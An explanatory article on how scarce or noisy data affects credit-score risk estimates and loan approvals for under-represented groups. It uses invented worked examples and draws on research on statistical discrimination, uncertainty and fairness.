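# Representation bias in credit scoring: how scarce data affects the estimated risk of marginalised groups

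## How do lenders estimate risk from data, and what is representation bias?

Credit scoring uses data on how earlier borrowers behaved to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and car-finance companies use the estimates to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. The method works best for people who resemble the borrowers in the data. Migrants, ethnic minorities, women in some countries and people on low incomes often do not, because few of them appear in the data or their records are short. Representation bias occurs when a model works poorly for people who are under-represented in its training data. The usual worry in lending is that scarce data makes such people look riskier than they are, so they lose access to credit. Scarce data can also simply make the estimates less reliable, too high for some people and too low for others. Telling which has happened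 requires evidence.

### From credit file to score

Ana, an invented applicant, is a 27-year-old American who wants a car loan. The lender starts with her credit file, a credit bureau's record of her loans and payments. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep most of these files in the US. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) describes how tens of thousands of firms send the bureaus monthly data on balances and repayments. The files also list any bankruptcies, applications for credit and debts sent to collectors. Ana's file shows a credit card she opened four years ago, a student loan, and a phone bill that went to a collection agency.

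A standard credit file contains no verified income or savings. Most payday loans, buy-now-pay-later loans and rent bills never reach the bureaus, and loans from family or friends never do. US law mostly lets lenders choose whether to report, so a person can repay a lender reliably for years without those payments appearing in their file.

A scoring company then turns the file into a number. The two main US scores, FICO and VantageScore, come from logit models, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes. Developers take a large set of old files, check which borrowers defaulted over the next 24 months, and fit the weights that best separate the defaulters from the rest. Default here means falling 90 or more days late on a payment. In outline the model is

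log odds of repaying = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the file and each w is a weight that the developers estimate from the data. As Gibbs and colleagues explain, the main features are payment history, the amount owed and the share of credit limits in use, the age of the accounts, the mix of credit types, and recent applications. US rules forbid the use of race or sex. The score itself is a straight-line rescaling of the log odds, usually to a range of 300 to 850.

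Suppose that on such a scale a score of 660 means ten repayers for every defaulter, and each extra 40 points doubles those odds. Ana scores 620, so her odds of repaying are five to one, and her probability of default (the estimated chance that a borrower will default within a set period) is one in six, or about 17%. On this invented scale, a fall from 800 to 700 raises the probability of default from 0.9% to 4.8%, while a fall from 600 to 500 raises it from 22% to 62%. A scoring error of a given size therefore distorts the estimated risk far more towards the bottom of the scale than at the top.

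### The cut-off

The cut-off is the score or estimated risk at which a lender stops approving applicants. A simple version follows from the money at stake. Say the car loan earns the lender $1,000 if Ana repays and loses it $6,000 if she defaults. With a probability of default p, the lender breaks even when

(1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 6,000

which gives p = 1/7, about 14.3%, or a score of roughly 631. At 620 Ana would cost the lender $167 on average, so it refuses her. In practice lenders also use scores to set prices and limits, and they often think in bands. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, give the usual ones for VantageScore 4.0: subprime up to 600, near prime from 601 to 660, prime from 661 to 780, and superprime above that.

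Now suppose that Ana's true chance of default is 12%. Lending to her would have earned the lender $160 on average, so the refusal was a mistake. The lender won't find out, because without the loan she can't show whether she would have repaid it.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher credit score than a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three repayers have scores of 700, 660 and 610, and two defaulters have scores of 640 and 580, the repayer has the higher score in five of the six repayer-defaulter pairs (the exception is 610 against 640). The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

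The AUC within a group depends only on how the score ranks its members. If a lender took 50 points off the score of every member of one group, the AUC within that group would not change, but the lender would refuse many more of them. Lenders can detect this kind of error by checking calibration, which means that people with the same score default at the same rate, whatever their group. Another property, balance, means that people who go on to repay receive the same average score, whatever their group. An invented score that takes only two values shows how a score can have one of these properties without the other.

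| | People scored 700 | Defaults among them | People scored 600 | Defaults among them | Average score of repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 686 |
| Group B | 40 | 4 | 60 | 24 | 650 |

The score is calibrated, because in both groups 10% of people with a score of 700 default, as do 40% of those with a score of 600. Yet balance fails, because people in Group B who repay have scores that are on average 36 points lower than those of repayers in Group A. This happens because Group B defaults more often overall (28 people in 100 against 16) and the score cannot identify all of its repayers. Anyone who calls a score biased has to say which property fails and in which direction. For instance, Bakker and colleagues found that Black borrowers in the US defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same score, a calibration failure in the opposite direction to the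 common complaint.

### Representation bias and its neighbours

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts the ways machine learning can go wrong by the stage at which each problem arises, using a loan-approval system as its running example. Representation bias occurs when the sample that developers use "under-represents some part of the population, and subsequently fails to generalize well" for some of the people on whom the model is later used. This can happen in several ways. Developers may use data from a different place or time. For example, data on Boston may not suit Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. The sampling method may also reach only some people, as when medical records cover only patients whom doctors thought ill enough to test.

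Representation bias can also arise without any flaw in the sampling. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it will make up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and the model will probably still be less robust for that group because it has less data to learn from. In such a sample of 10,000 borrowers, with 8% of each group defaulting, the majority supplies 760 defaulters and the minority 40. The developers therefore have only 40 cases from which to learn anything distinctive about how default comes about in the minority. The fitting procedure also minimises average error over all borrowers, so a mistake that affects only the minority adds little to that average.

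In an earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) remark that where data are lacking, the learned function will be "more uncertain" for new cases. Neither this uncertainty nor the definition of representation bias implies that the estimated risk of an under-represented group will be too high.

Suresh and Guttag distinguish representation bias from several other problems, three of which matter for credit. Historical bias arises when the data accurately describe a problem in the world, for example if past discrimination left a group poorer and so more likely to default. Measurement bias arises when a feature or outcome is a poor proxy for what developers care about, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. Suresh and Guttag's examples include a credit score used as a proxy for "creditworthiness".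 Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same variable means different things.

These distinctions help predict whether more data will improve a model. In one of the paper's scenarios, a medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds more women's records. Her colleague's hiring model marks women down, and adding more women doesn't change this because the problem was in the human ratings he trained it on. The categories overlap, though, and a credit model could easily have several of these problems at once.

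### Three things that "scarce data" can mean

People who say that lenders lack data on a group may have any of three problems in mind:

- **Small group sample:** few borrowers from the group are in the data on which developers train the model.
- **Thin file:** the individual's own credit file has few accounts or a short history.
- **Missing outcomes:** there is no repayment record for people whom lenders refused.

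A group can have a small sample, thin files or missing outcomes without having the other two problems. For example, a lender might have 100,000 past borrowers, of whom 400 belong to a long-settled minority. Each of the 400 has twenty years of accounts on file, and the lender has approved nearly every applicant from this minority. The group's sample is small, but it has neither thin files nor missing outcomes. The same lender might also have 20,000 student borrowers, each with a single eight-month-old card. Their sample is large but their files are thin, and adding more students to the training data would not add anything to the existing files.

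A small group sample fits the formal definition of representation bias directly, and missing outcomes fit it as a case of uneven sampling. A thin file fits less well. It is closer to what Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias, because it makes the inputs less informative for some people than for others, even when the training data include plenty of people like them. Thin files also shrink the group sample, however. *Credit Invisibles* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015) notes that model builders leave out files they judge too sparse for a reliable prediction, and the finished model then gives such files no score.

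Which repayment outcomes are missing depends on whose loans the model is trained on. Someone refused by one bank may still hold a card from another. A bureau-wide score can use their repayment record on that card, but the record is missing from the first bank's model if the bank trains it only on its own loans.

### Who lacks data

The best-known count of people without a credit file, who are called credit-invisible, comes from Brevoort and colleagues at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). They subtracted the number of credit files from the number of adults in the census and estimated that about 26 million adults, or 11%, were credit-invisible in December 2010. Another 19 million had files that a commercial model could not score, about half because they had insufficient history and half because they had no recent activity.

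The first of those figures was roughly double what it should have been. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cut it to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. The original data had left out files that held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so people with such files appeared to have none. The 2015 study had also counted files that held only lenders' inquiries, a smaller error that made the figure too low.

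| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| File without a score: stale | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| File without a score: insufficient history | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction mostly moved people from "no file" to "file without a score". The share of adults without a score barely changed, from about 19% to about 18%, then fell to around 12.5% in 2020.

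The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives matching totals of 7 million credit-invisible adults and 25 million with a "thin file", but it uses the second label loosely. By Kambara's percentages, about 15 million of the 25 million have stale files, and only about 10 million have too little history. The count also excludes thin files that do get a score. The number of those depends on the scoring model, because FICO requires an account at least six months old and VantageScore 4.0 does not.

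The evidence on which groups lack credit files is weaker than people often assume. The 2015 study estimated that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible, compared with 9% of white and Asian adults. The share was almost 30% in low-income neighbourhoods and 4% in upper-income ones. The 2025 correction did not break the figures down by group, so estimates of these gaps still rely on the faulty data.

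Bakker and colleagues got different results by linking each person's census records to their credit file. About 91% of Americans in their data have a file by age 30. The share is 94% for Black people and 93% for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth. Black 30-year-olds also have only slightly fewer accounts on file than white 30-year-olds, with an average of 10 compared with 11.

The conflict could arise partly because Brevoort and colleagues inferred racial differences from the make-up of neighbourhoods, whereas the linked data record each person's own race. The missing collections-only files probably matter too. Bakker and colleagues find that serious delinquencies by age 30 are about twice as common among Black people as among white people, and that unpaid phone and utility bills in collection are the most common source. A dataset without such files would tend to omit more Black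 adults than white adults.

The linked data deserve more weight on race and class, but they cover only people with a Social Security number whom the Census Bureau could find in its 2000 or 2010 count. This leaves out most recent migrants, whom one would expect to lack US credit files. The 9% without a file also looks high compared with the CFPB's 2.7%. Bakker and colleagues suggest that some credit files belong to people who are no longer in the census population, such as emigrants. Subtracting the number of files from the population would then undercount people without a file.

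In low- and middle-income economies, women, poor adults and rural residents were less likely to borrow formally than men, richer adults and city dwellers, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025). In India, 36% of women aged 18 to 64 had active credit in 2025, up from 19% in 2017, according to *From Borrowers to Builders* (2026), a joint study by the credit bureau TransUnion CIBIL, NITI Aayog and MicroSave Consulting. The study gives no matching figure for men. In a separate count of retail loans, TransUnion CIBIL (2026) found that women made up 30% of consumers with active credit in March 2026, up from 22% nine years earlier.

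Even so, 36% of Indian women is about 160 million people, so a model trained on the national bureau's data has plenty of women to learn from, though a single lender with few female customers might not have enough. For many of the other women, the more likely problems are that their credit file is thin, outdated or missing and that, where lenders have rejected them, there is no repayment outcome to record.

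## Why does scarce data make a prediction less certain?

Suppose 8% of the people in some group would default on a loan. A lender with records on 500 people from this group should expect about 40 defaulters, but by luck it could easily have 34 or 46. The fewer borrowers it has, the more luck affects its estimate of the group's default rate, even if it sampled them at random.

### The standard error of a default rate

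The standard error measures how far a sample's default rate typically falls from the true rate. Count each default as 1 and each repayment as 0. If the true rate is p, one borrower's outcome has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent borrowers add up, so the number of defaults among n borrowers has a variance of np(1 − p). Turning that number into a rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

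standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With a default rate of 8% and 500 borrowers, this gives 1.2 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a lender that observes 8% gets a 95% interval of about 5.6% to 10.4%. With 50,000 borrowers the interval is about 7.8% to 8.2%. A hundred times as much data makes it only ten times narrower. The interval also stretches as far below 8% as above it, so the small sample has made the rate less certain without making the group look riskier. (The formula assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, which makes the real uncertainty larger.)

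A scoring model needs much more than one average rate. If 50 of the 500 borrowers recently missed a payment and 20% of those 50 defaulted, the interval for their default rate runs from about 9% to 31%. Real datasets can be this sparse. German Credit, a dataset on a German bank's clients that researchers often use to test fairness methods, classes 30% of the clients as bad payers. In *M²FGB* (2025), a paper on one such method, the smallest subgroup is women over 30, with 78 people in the training set. If 30% of them were bad payers, the interval would run from about 20% to 40%. Large datasets have the same problem once analysts combine attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 subgroups, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as analysts add attributes.

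### What happens when developers pool the data

Developers usually fit one model to everybody. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express such a model's overall error as the average of its errors in each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a change that cuts its error by 10 points and raises the majority's by 1 point raises overall error by 0.45 points, so a procedure that minimises overall error will reject the change.

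The same arithmetic applies to each weight in the model. Suppose each missed payment raises the risk of default by 10 points in the majority and 4 points in the minority, and the groups are otherwise alike. If developers fit a straight line to the pooled data by least squares, the estimated effect is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 points. The model overstates the risk of minority borrowers by 5.7 points per missed payment. Data on ten times as many borrowers in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 9.7. If the two effects were swapped, the model would understate the minority's risk by the same amount.

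Pooling has a large advantage, though, which is that the majority's records help wherever the groups are alike. Rolf and colleagues work through a linear model in which two groups share every weight and differ only in their base level. The expected squared error for group g is

σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

where σ² is the error that no model could avoid, n_g is the group's sample, n is the total sample and d is the number of features. Only the base level has to come from the group's own records. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, tried the alternative of a separate model for each group, and errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

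Most developers also use regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error that the procedure minimises. Suppose a pattern occurs in n borrowers, whose outcomes differ from the rest of the model's predictions by m on average. If the penalty is λ times the squared weight, least squares gives the pattern a weight of

w = m × n / (n + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 50, the model keeps 99% of a pattern that occurs in 4,000 borrowers and 44% of one that occurs in 40. This is usually sensible, since many patterns in 40 borrowers are coincidences. But the penalty shrinks a real pattern just as much if it occurs only in a small group.

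### How error falls as a group's sample grows

Chen and colleagues split a group's prediction error into three parts. Variance is the error that arises because a different training sample would have produced a different model. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many such samples, because the type of model doesn't fit the group well. The third part, which they call noise, is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make. "Irreducible error" is a clearer term here, since noise in a credit score also includes errors that better modelling could remove. More records reduce the variance, but developers need new features to lower the irreducible error.

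A learning curve shows how error changes with the size of the sample. Chen and colleagues use the form

error in the group = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training records, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is a floor that no amount of similar data can lower. They tested it on 32,561 people from US census data, predicting who earned over $50,000 a year without using sex as a feature. Their model missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between the sexes in missed high earners shrank by 40%. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data.

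Group size was a poor guide to accuracy in their second test, which involved predicting deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%.

Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training records from none to all while keeping the total number fixed. They did this on five datasets, which covered photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and the same census incomes. In the two image datasets, overall error rose steeply once a group's share fell below 10% or 20%. They then fitted a curve to the error, with one term for the number of records from the group and another for the total number of records. For photographs of animals, doubling the group's records reduced the first term by about 28%. For women in the census data, it reduced that term by only about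 1%, and the total number of records mattered far more. They warn that quite different parameters fit the same data, so these figures are rough.

Some groups need their own data much more than others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in image and text models. They further trained existing models on eleven mixes of data, in which a given group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the mix contained only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the mix contained none of them. A group's rarity in the original training data did not predict how much it would gain from more of its own data. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally.

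When groups' records are pooled, a model needs a group's own records to the extent that it must treat that group differently. Mathematical guarantees have to allow for the worst case. In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), the bound on a group's error rate is the overall bound divided by the group's share of the population, so an overall bound of 1% becomes 20% for a group that makes up 5%.

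None of these learning curves comes from loan data. The closest evidence is in *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which found that giving minority borrowers more weight in training barely changed the accuracy gap in US credit files. The sparse information in those borrowers' files mattered more.

### Two accounts or twelve

A borrower's file is also a sample of that person's own behaviour. A lender may see ten months without a missed payment and want to know whether the borrower is careful and misses 1% of payments on average, or careless and misses 5%. If the file has two accounts with 20 payments in total, a careful borrower has an 82% chance of missing none and a careless one 36%, so a careful borrower is only 2.3 times as likely to have this record. With twelve accounts and 120 payments, the chances are 30% and 0.2%, and the ratio is about 140. The real difference between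 the two files is smaller, because someone who loses a job may miss payments on every account at once, but the lender still learns much more from the file with twelve accounts.

Other people's records don't make up for this. Suppose the lender has a million past borrowers with exactly the same clean two-account file, and 9% of them defaulted. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, so the lender knows the group's default rate almost exactly. Yet two-thirds of these people might have had a 3% risk and the other third a 21% risk. Because their files are identical, the model has to give them all 9%, however many more such files the lender collects. That estimate is too high for most of them and far too low for the rest.

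Blattner and Nelson measured how much worse credit scores perform on thin files, using VantageScore 3.0 and a sample of US mortgage applicants. To include people whom mortgage lenders had refused, they checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on other loans within two years. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) found that, in one population with thin files, credit bureau data had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

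These gaps probably overstate how much information is missing from the files. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a conventional score with a new default model. Among minority borrowers, the conventional score had an AUC of 0.77 on thin files and 0.88 on thick ones, while the new model reached 0.87 and 0.90. Some thin files therefore evidently contain information that the conventional score doesn't use. AUC also depends on how much risk varies within a population, so any comparison of AUCs between thin and thick files is a little unfair.

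### Uncertainty that data can remove, and chance

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric. In the example of the million borrowers, the variance in who defaults is 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082. The difference between the 3% and 21% types accounts for only 0.007 of this, or 9%. A lender that could tell the types apart perfectly would make much fairer estimates, but the other 91% of the variance would remain, because nobody can know which of the low-risk borrowers will fall ill or lose a job. Blattner and Nelson suggest that such shocks could make a first default harder to predict for minority and low-income borrowers, whose earnings are more exposed to recessions. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports similar difficulty with another life event, even with training samples of up to 3 million people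 from a national register.

How much of the uncertainty counts as chance depends on what the lender can observe. If it has only the two-account file, it can't tell the 3% type from the 21% type, and the difference might as well be chance. Bank statements might let it tell them apart. However, *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs a larger dataset. A lender that adds features to compensate for thin files therefore needs more borrowers from each group, and it may not have enough from a small group.

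### How a model can report its uncertainty

Ana, the car-loan applicant with a score of 620, had an estimated default risk of 17%. Her score would be the same whether that estimate came from 100,000 borrowers with files like hers or from 50, but the estimate would be much less certain with 50. With 100,000 borrowers, the 95% interval would be 16.8% to 17.2%. With 50, it would be about 7% to 27%, which extends well to both sides of the lender's cut-off of 14.3%.

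A lender can't tell from the score alone how much data supports it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers lenders that withhold or flag uncertain predictions, and measures uncertainty by entropy, which peaks when the predicted probability is 50%. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses 4p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and this formula peaks at the same point. Both measures depend only on the predicted probability, so they give Ana's score the same uncertainty whether the model learned from 50 similar borrowers or 100,000.

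A developer can estimate an interval with the bootstrap, which means drawing many new training sets at random from the original data, allowing repeats, refitting the model to each, and recording the range of predictions for the same applicant. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a simpler method for points-based scores and attaches a confidence interval to the probability for each total score. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, note that research on fair models rarely quantifies uncertainty. They also warn that a fairness penalty can make bootstrap intervals artificially narrow. Ordinary regularisation can do the same, because a weight that the penalty pulls close to zero in every refit will hardly vary, even if it is wrong.

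An ensemble is a set of models that differ in their training sample, design or random starting values. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, builds on the fact that equally accurate models can give the same person meaningfully different predictions. If ten such models estimate Ana's risk at anywhere from 11% to 24%, the lender knows that her 17% estimate depends heavily on which model it picked. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that an estimate is reliable, because they can share a mistake.

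Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible outcomes instead of a probability. The lender tests the model on past borrowers who were not in the training data. Suppose 90% of the defaulters among them had a predicted risk of at least 10%, and 90% of the repayers had a predicted risk of at most 25%. A new applicant's set then includes "default" if their predicted risk is 10% or more, and "repay" if it is 25% or less. Someone at 5% gets only "repay", someone at 40% gets only "default", and Ana gets both. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), ambiguous cases like hers go to a human.

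If new applicants resemble the past borrowers, about 90% of future defaulters will have "default" in their prediction set. But this is an average, and the rate could be 91% in a majority that supplies 95% of the defaulters and 71% in the minority that supplies the rest. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to control such gaps. However, *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites experiments with human decision-makers which suggest that equalising coverage may increase disparities in the final decisions. A set that contains both outcomes also doesn't show a loan officer whether the cause is a small group sample, a thin file or chance, and each calls for a different response.

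Everyday credit scoring indicates uncertainty only crudely, by giving the sparsest files no score. FICO, for example, doesn't score files that contain only collections or public records, but a file that just meets its minimum requirements gets a three-digit score like any other.

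## Does uncertainty alone make a group look riskier?

Uncertainty alone doesn't change a group's average estimated risk if the lender knows how reliable its information is and what the group's average risk is. Poor information makes good payers in the group look riskier than they are and bad payers look safer. Whether the group then gets fewer loans depends mostly on how strict the lender is.

The standard model comes from labour economics. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer who sees each applicant's race or sex and a test score that measures ability with some error. Most of his three-page paper deals with groups that the employer believes differ in average ability, or in how much their ability varies. Only one paragraph, near the end, covers the case that matters for scarce data, in which the test is less reliable for one group. Aigner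 and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, developed that case further, citing evidence that the SAT, an American college entrance test, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones.

### A noisy signal of creditworthiness

Replace the employer with a lender. Each applicant has a true creditworthiness q, which follows a normal distribution with the group's mean μ and variance σ². The lender can't see q. It sees a signal y = q + u, where u is noise that averages zero, has variance σᵤ² and is unrelated to q. The lender's best estimate of q is then a weighted average of the signal and the group mean:

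estimate = γ × y + (1 − γ) × μ, where γ = σ² / (σ² + σᵤ²)

The weight γ is the signal's reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people. If γ is 1, the signal has no noise and the lender can rely on it alone. If γ is 0, the signal carries no information and everyone gets the group mean. In between, the lender discounts unusual signals, because some of what makes them unusual is probably luck. With a group mean of 0, an applicant with a signal of +2 gets an estimate of 1.6 if γ is 0.8, but only 0.8 if γ is 0.4. This pull towards an average, here the group's own, is called shrinkage.

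In the next example, two groups are equally creditworthy, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the signal has a reliability of 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

The noise averages zero, so the average signal in each group equals the group mean. The average estimate is therefore γμ + (1 − γ)μ = μ, which is 0 for both groups, so the noise hasn't made either group look riskier.

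For people with true creditworthiness q, the average signal is q, so their average estimate is γq + (1 − γ)μ. Good payers at q = +1 get an average estimate of 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Bad payers at q = −1 get −0.8 and −0.4. The errors cancel across each group, even though the estimates are on average too low for good payers and too high for bad payers.

The estimates also vary less than true creditworthiness does. The variance of the signal is σ²/γ, and multiplying the signal by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so the variance of the estimates is γσ². Their standard deviation is therefore 0.89 in the first group and 0.63 in the second, although true creditworthiness varies equally in both.

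In this model, noise overstates the risk of a group's good payers but not the risk of the group as a whole. The estimates are calibrated, because applicants with an estimate of 0.5 have an average creditworthiness of 0.5 in either group. But balance fails, because among people more creditworthy than their group's mean, the average estimate is 0.64 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. Balance can therefore fail even when two groups default equally often.

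People disagree about whether to call this discrimination. Aigner and Cain argue that it isn't discrimination between groups, because each group's average pay (or, here, average estimate) matches its average ability. But Phelps wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical", and a reliable borrower whose file gives little clear information can still be rated as too risky.

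### How strict is the cut-off?

Suppose the lender approves everyone with an estimate above +0.5. In the first group, this cut-off is 0.56 standard deviations above the average estimate, and 28.8% of applicants clear it. In the second group, the estimates are closer together, so the same cut-off is 0.79 standard deviations above the average, and only 21.5% clear it. If the cut-off is −0.5 instead, the narrower spread keeps more of the second group above it, so the lender approves 78.5% of them, compared with 71.2% of the first group.

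| Applicants approved | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off (+0.5): whole group | 28.8% | 21.5% |
| Strict cut-off: good payers at q = +1 | 77% | 42% |
| Strict cut-off: bad payers at q = −1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Lenient cut-off (−0.5): whole group | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| Lenient cut-off: good payers at q = +1 | 99.9% | 97% |
| Lenient cut-off: bad payers at q = −1 | 23% | 58% |

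Noise therefore reduces a group's approvals only when the cut-off is stricter than the group's mean. It makes good payers at +1 worse off in both cases, but only slightly when the cut-off is lenient. The extra approvals in the lenient case go mostly to people a better-informed lender would have refused, and some of them will take on debt they can't repay.

The effect grows quickly as lenders become more selective. With a cut-off of +1, 13.2% of the first group and 5.7% of the second pass. With a cut-off of +2, 1.3% and 0.08% pass, a ratio of about 16 to 1. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which the chance that the group with more informative signals takes every place approaches one as the number of candidates per place rises.

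### Which loan markets are strict?

Whether a cut-off is strict or lenient depends on the group. On Ana's car loan, the lender breaks even at a default risk of 14.3%. A lender that knew only each group's default rate would approve everyone from a group in which 8% default and nobody from a group in which 20% do. Poor information about individuals therefore tends to raise approvals in the first group and lower them in the second.

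Loans with thin margins and large losses are the most likely to have strict cut-offs. If a default costs 24 times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a 4% default rate, and many groups will have a higher average risk than that. A high-interest lender that loses only twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 33%, so its cut-off would be lenient for nearly any group. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, calls the strict kind of market "cherry-picking" and the lenient kind "lemon-dropping".

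A single cut-off can also be strict for one group and lenient for another. Suppose the cut-off is −0.5 and the groups have means of 0 and −1. When the reliability of the lender's information falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for both groups, approvals rise from 71.2% to 78.5% in the group with the higher mean and fall from 28.8% to 21.5% in the other. The gap widens from 42 to 57 percentage points.

Reich shows that this can happen even if the lender never sees who belongs to which group. If income, debts and assets account for the difference in the groups' average creditworthiness, a score built from them pulls the estimates for each group towards that group's mean. She tested this on a US household survey, predicting who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school did, compared with 89% of the rest. When the only predictors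 were total assets, total debt and monthly income, less-educated people who paid their bills were less likely to clear the cut-off than more-educated people who paid theirs, wherever she set it.

She then used many more variables for the less-educated group, such as food security and family structure. At many cut-offs, this meant the lender would approve a larger share of the group's good payers. It worked less well at lenient cut-offs, where spreading the scores out also pushed more people below the cut-off. On her figures, the average less-educated person would be at the cut-off if a default cost about eight times what a repaid loan earned. The car loan's cut-off, based on a ratio of six, would be lenient. Missed household bills are only a rough stand-in for loan defaults.

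The best evidence on actual loans comes from the US mortgage market. In Blattner and Nelson's estimated model, more precise scores raise minority applicants' approval rate, as expected with a strict cut-off. However, the model assumes normal distributions and a lender who knows how noisy each group's scores are. The result may not carry over to credit cards or car loans.

### Does the result need normal distributions?

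The result about averages holds for any distribution of ability, which is the setting used in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022). As long as the decision-maker updates correctly, more informative signals spread the estimates out but leave their average unchanged.

The result about approvals holds less generally. In the earlier example of borrowers with identical clean files, two-thirds have a 3% risk of default and one-third have a 21% risk, for an average of 9%. If the lender's cut-off is 8%, stricter than the average, a lender with perfect information approves the two-thirds at 3%. A lender with no information treats everyone as a 9% risk and approves nobody. But if the lender has a record that flags half of the risky borrowers and none of the safe ones, the unflagged borrowers have an average risk of 6.6%, and it approves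 all of them, which is 83% of the group. A moderate loss of information therefore raises approvals despite the strict cut-off, while a total loss cuts them to zero. Default risk is often lopsided like this, with many safe borrowers and a few risky ones, so comparing the cut-off with the group's mean is a useful guide to how lost information affects approvals, but it is not always right.

A group with poor data can have a lower average credit score even if the lender has not overestimated its average risk. In the same example, on the invented scale used for Ana's score, a 3% risk is a score of about 728 and a 21% risk is about 604. The group's average score is 686 with perfect information and 661 with none, when the lender estimates everybody's risk at 9%. The average estimated risk is 9% in both cases, but the average score is 25 points lower without information because scores follow the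 logarithm of the odds.

Escudé and colleagues also add a cost of assessing each candidate, which makes things worse for the noisier group. In the normal example with the strict cut-off, if the profit on a loan equals the borrower's creditworthiness minus 0.5, the lender makes 0.16 per applicant in the group with a reliability of 0.8. It makes only 0.08 in the group with a reliability of 0.4, because it is worse at identifying good borrowers there. If assessing an application costs 0.1, the lender will do better to reject everyone in the second group without assessing them. US lenders are not allowed to do this by race, but a rule against assessing anyone with fewer than three accounts would exclude people with thin files in the same way.

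### What if the lender misjudges the noise?

The lender in the standard model knows how reliable each group's signals are and discounts them accordingly. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the reliability and takes noisy estimates at face value. This reverses the result, because noise spreads out the raw signals and so places more people from the noisier group at both extremes.

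| Applicants approved | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lender allows for noise, strict cut-off | 28.8% | 21.5% |
| Lender allows for noise, lenient cut-off | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| Lender takes signals at face value, strict cut-off | 32.7% | 37.6% |
| Lender takes signals at face value, lenient cut-off | 67.3% | 62.4% |

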